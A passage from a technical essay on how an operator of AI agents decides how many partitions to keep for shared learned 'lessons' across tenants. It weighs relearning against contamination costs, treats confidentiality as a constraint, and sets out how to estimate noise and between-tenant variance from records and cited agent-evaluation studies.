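Confidentiality should therefore be a constraint in the calculation. The operator first rules out every arrangement that would show a tenant's confidential lessons to anyone the tenant hasn't approved, then chooses the one with the lowest cost from the rest. Donahue and Kleinberg similarly take it as fixed that organisations won't share their data, and acknowledge that this puts the requirement above lower error.

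The operator can still calculate how much a constraint adds to the monthly cost. In the example with C at 1,000 and D at 100,000, the cost is lowest with ten partitions, at 20,000 a month. If 20 tenants each need their own partition, the cost rises to 25,000, so keeping them apart adds 5,000 a month. The operator can show tenants this figure and ask whether any of them would agree to share.

With 200 tenants, relearning and contamination would total about 200,000, which is a good reason to apply the constraint only to the lessons that need it. Suppose confidential lessons account for a tenth of each. Keeping those lessons in 200 partitions and the rest in ten would reduce the total to about 38,000.

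The constraint covers what the operator permits, but faulty software can still break it. The budget should therefore include some money for testing the boundaries, whatever k is.

### What an operator can measure

Most of the quantities for choosing k can come from records that a careful operator already keeps:

- For C, look for lessons that agents in one partition discovered after another partition already had them, and add up the time those agents spent. The operator needs permission to compare confidential partitions this way.
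- For D, record what each bad lesson cost and how many agents could read it, then estimate the cost if every agent could have read it.
- For the share that crosses every boundary, add a test for leaks to the count of false lessons that several partitions have in common. The operator can plant a harmless marked lesson in one partition and search for it from the others.

For tasks that either succeed or fail, the noise variance s is about p × (1 − p), where p is the success rate. But to learn whether a lesson helps, the operator also needs results from agents that didn't have it. Comparing two equal groups doubles the noise variance, which would raise the threshold from 25 to 50 if the benefit varied between tenants as much as the success rate does.

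The variance between tenants is much harder to measure. Tenants' observed success rates differ partly by chance, so the operator has to subtract the noise:

t = variance of observed rates − s/n

With five trials each, the example's tenants would show a variance of about 0.06, of which 0.05 is noise. But a variance calculated from 20 tenants is typically off by about 0.02, twice t itself, so the estimate of t could easily be zero or 0.03. Averaging over 50 similar lessons would cut the error to about 0.003 if the lessons' results were independent. An operator should therefore estimate t for a type of lesson rather than for each lesson separately.

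In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) developed a method for estimating how much of the variation in agents' success comes from the model, the task, the software around the model, and combinations of these. They applied it to about 30,000 agent runs. An operator could use the same method to compare tenants, tasks and model families at once. The groups have to overlap, because if every tenant uses only one model family, the operator can't tell whether a difference comes from the tenant or the model. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives another reason to break the results down, warning that an overall average can hide poor performance in one domain.

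Hardy and colleagues found that when they had data from only a few kinds of software surrounding the models, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator with three model families has the same problem, because three groups are too few to measure the variance between families well, even with thousands of trials in each.

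The operator can then compare the arrangements directly by running the same saved tasks with pooled lessons, separate lessons and a mix, using only lessons that the tenants have agreed to share. In *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proved that, for clients with similar amounts of data, either one shared model or fully separate models is close to the best possible, depending on how much the clients differ. They suggest training both ways and keeping whichever has the lower test error. "Close" allows for a constant factor, so even the halved error from partial pooling at 25 trials counts as a tie under the theorem.
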